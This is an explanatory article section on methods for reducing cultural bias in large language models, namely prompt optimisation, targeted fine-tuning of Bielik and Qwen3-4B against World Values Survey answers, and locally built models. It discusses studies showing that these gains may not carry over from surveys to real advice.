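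Software can also search for better prompts. In *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, Eren, Cook and colleagues (2026) used the tool DSPy to try different prompts on open-weight models and keep those that brought answers closest to a country's survey results. These prompts beat handwritten ones in most but not all settings. DSPy selects prompts using the same distance from survey results that the researchers report, so a better score doesn't establish that the model would give better advice.

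Naming a culture can also encourage stereotypes, as in the earlier experiment where it made models' open-ended writing more uniform. Eren and colleagues also cite research in which models that were less like Western populations gave more varied answers, but more that conflicted with human-rights principles.

### Targeted fine-tuning

Developers can instead change the model itself through fine-tuning, a short period of extra training. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) tested this in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*. They asked three models how important God is in life, on a scale of 1 to 10, from the point of view of 63 groups defined by country, sex, age and education. They calculated the Wasserstein distance between the models' answers and those of World Values Survey respondents.

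Bielik, a Polish model, did worst on five groups of Americans. The researchers trained it on those groups' most common answers to 236 questions unrelated to religion, then asked it about God again. The training took less than 15 minutes on one chip because they left the original parameters unchanged and trained only a small set of additional ones.

| Groups | Average change in distance from real answers |
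|---|---|
| Five targeted American groups | −16.8% |
| Other American groups | +6.3% |
| Slovak groups | −10.4% |
| Chinese groups | +50.2% |

For Chinese men over 65 with little education, the distance rose by 251%. But the average change across all the untargeted groups was not statistically significant, so a developer who checked only the average could have missed the damage.

Czolgowski and Iyasele argue that Bielik learned something general about the targeted Americans, since it improved on a subject missing from its training. Their other results suggest a simpler explanation, that training made Bielik give higher numbers for nearly everyone. This brought its answers closer to those of religious Americans and Slovaks, but not to those of secular Chinese people. Training on each group's most common answer also gives a model no information about minority opinions within the group.

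The same method failed with Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. After training on answers from five Chinese groups, the model's answers moved further from those of four groups and stayed about as far from those of the fifth. The average distance for the five groups rose by 13.9%, but the increase was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Both results come from a single survey question, so fine-tuning may work better or worse on other subjects.

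### Broader data and local models

More text in a local language will help only if it contains local ideas. Czolgowski and Iyasele describe an experiment by Jinnai in which a model trained on Japanese moral norms written in English did better than one trained on Western norms written in Japanese. Translating American training data into more languages could therefore improve a model's fluency without reducing its American bias.

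A model's country of origin is a poor guide to its values. Before fine-tuning, the Chinese model Qwen gave answers about God that were further from Chinese people's answers (a distance of 0.436) than those of Google's Gemma (0.199) or Bielik (0.173). Qwen tended to answer 7 or 8 whichever group it was representing, while 52% of Chinese respondents chose 1. Qwen was also by far the smallest of the three models, which may partly explain the gap. In *CCD-Bench*, models from the same company tended to make similar choices, but DeepSeek and Qwen, which are both Chinese, fell into different clusters.

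A local model may also be built on a foreign one. The version of SEA-LION in Singapore's exercise was based on Google's Gemma 2. Such models can still be better at a region's languages or more accurate about its customs, but tests of values don't measure either. A government that funds one should separately test its values, its language skills and its accuracy about local customs.

### Whether gains carry over

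Most of the evidence for these remedies comes from surveys, and a model's survey answers can be a poor guide to its other behaviour. Didenko and colleagues cite a study that ranked the values models expressed in a questionnaire and, separately, in free-text answers about concrete situations. For the typical model, the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.04. They also cite research in which models' stated values correlated below 0.3 with their choices in a donation task.

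Some evidence suggests that gains can carry over. Czolgowski and Iyasele describe CultureLLM, a project that fine-tuned models on examples based on the World Values Survey and made them better at recognising offensive language and bias. However, these are classification tasks, and success at them doesn't show that a model gives better advice about a marriage or a job.

Developers could test a remedy for cultural bias by comparing the original and altered models on requests that were not used to design it, such as wedding plans, career advice and children's stories. Reviewers should come from the targeted culture and from other cultures that the change might harm. They should also read many answers together, because a stereotype may be visible only across the set.
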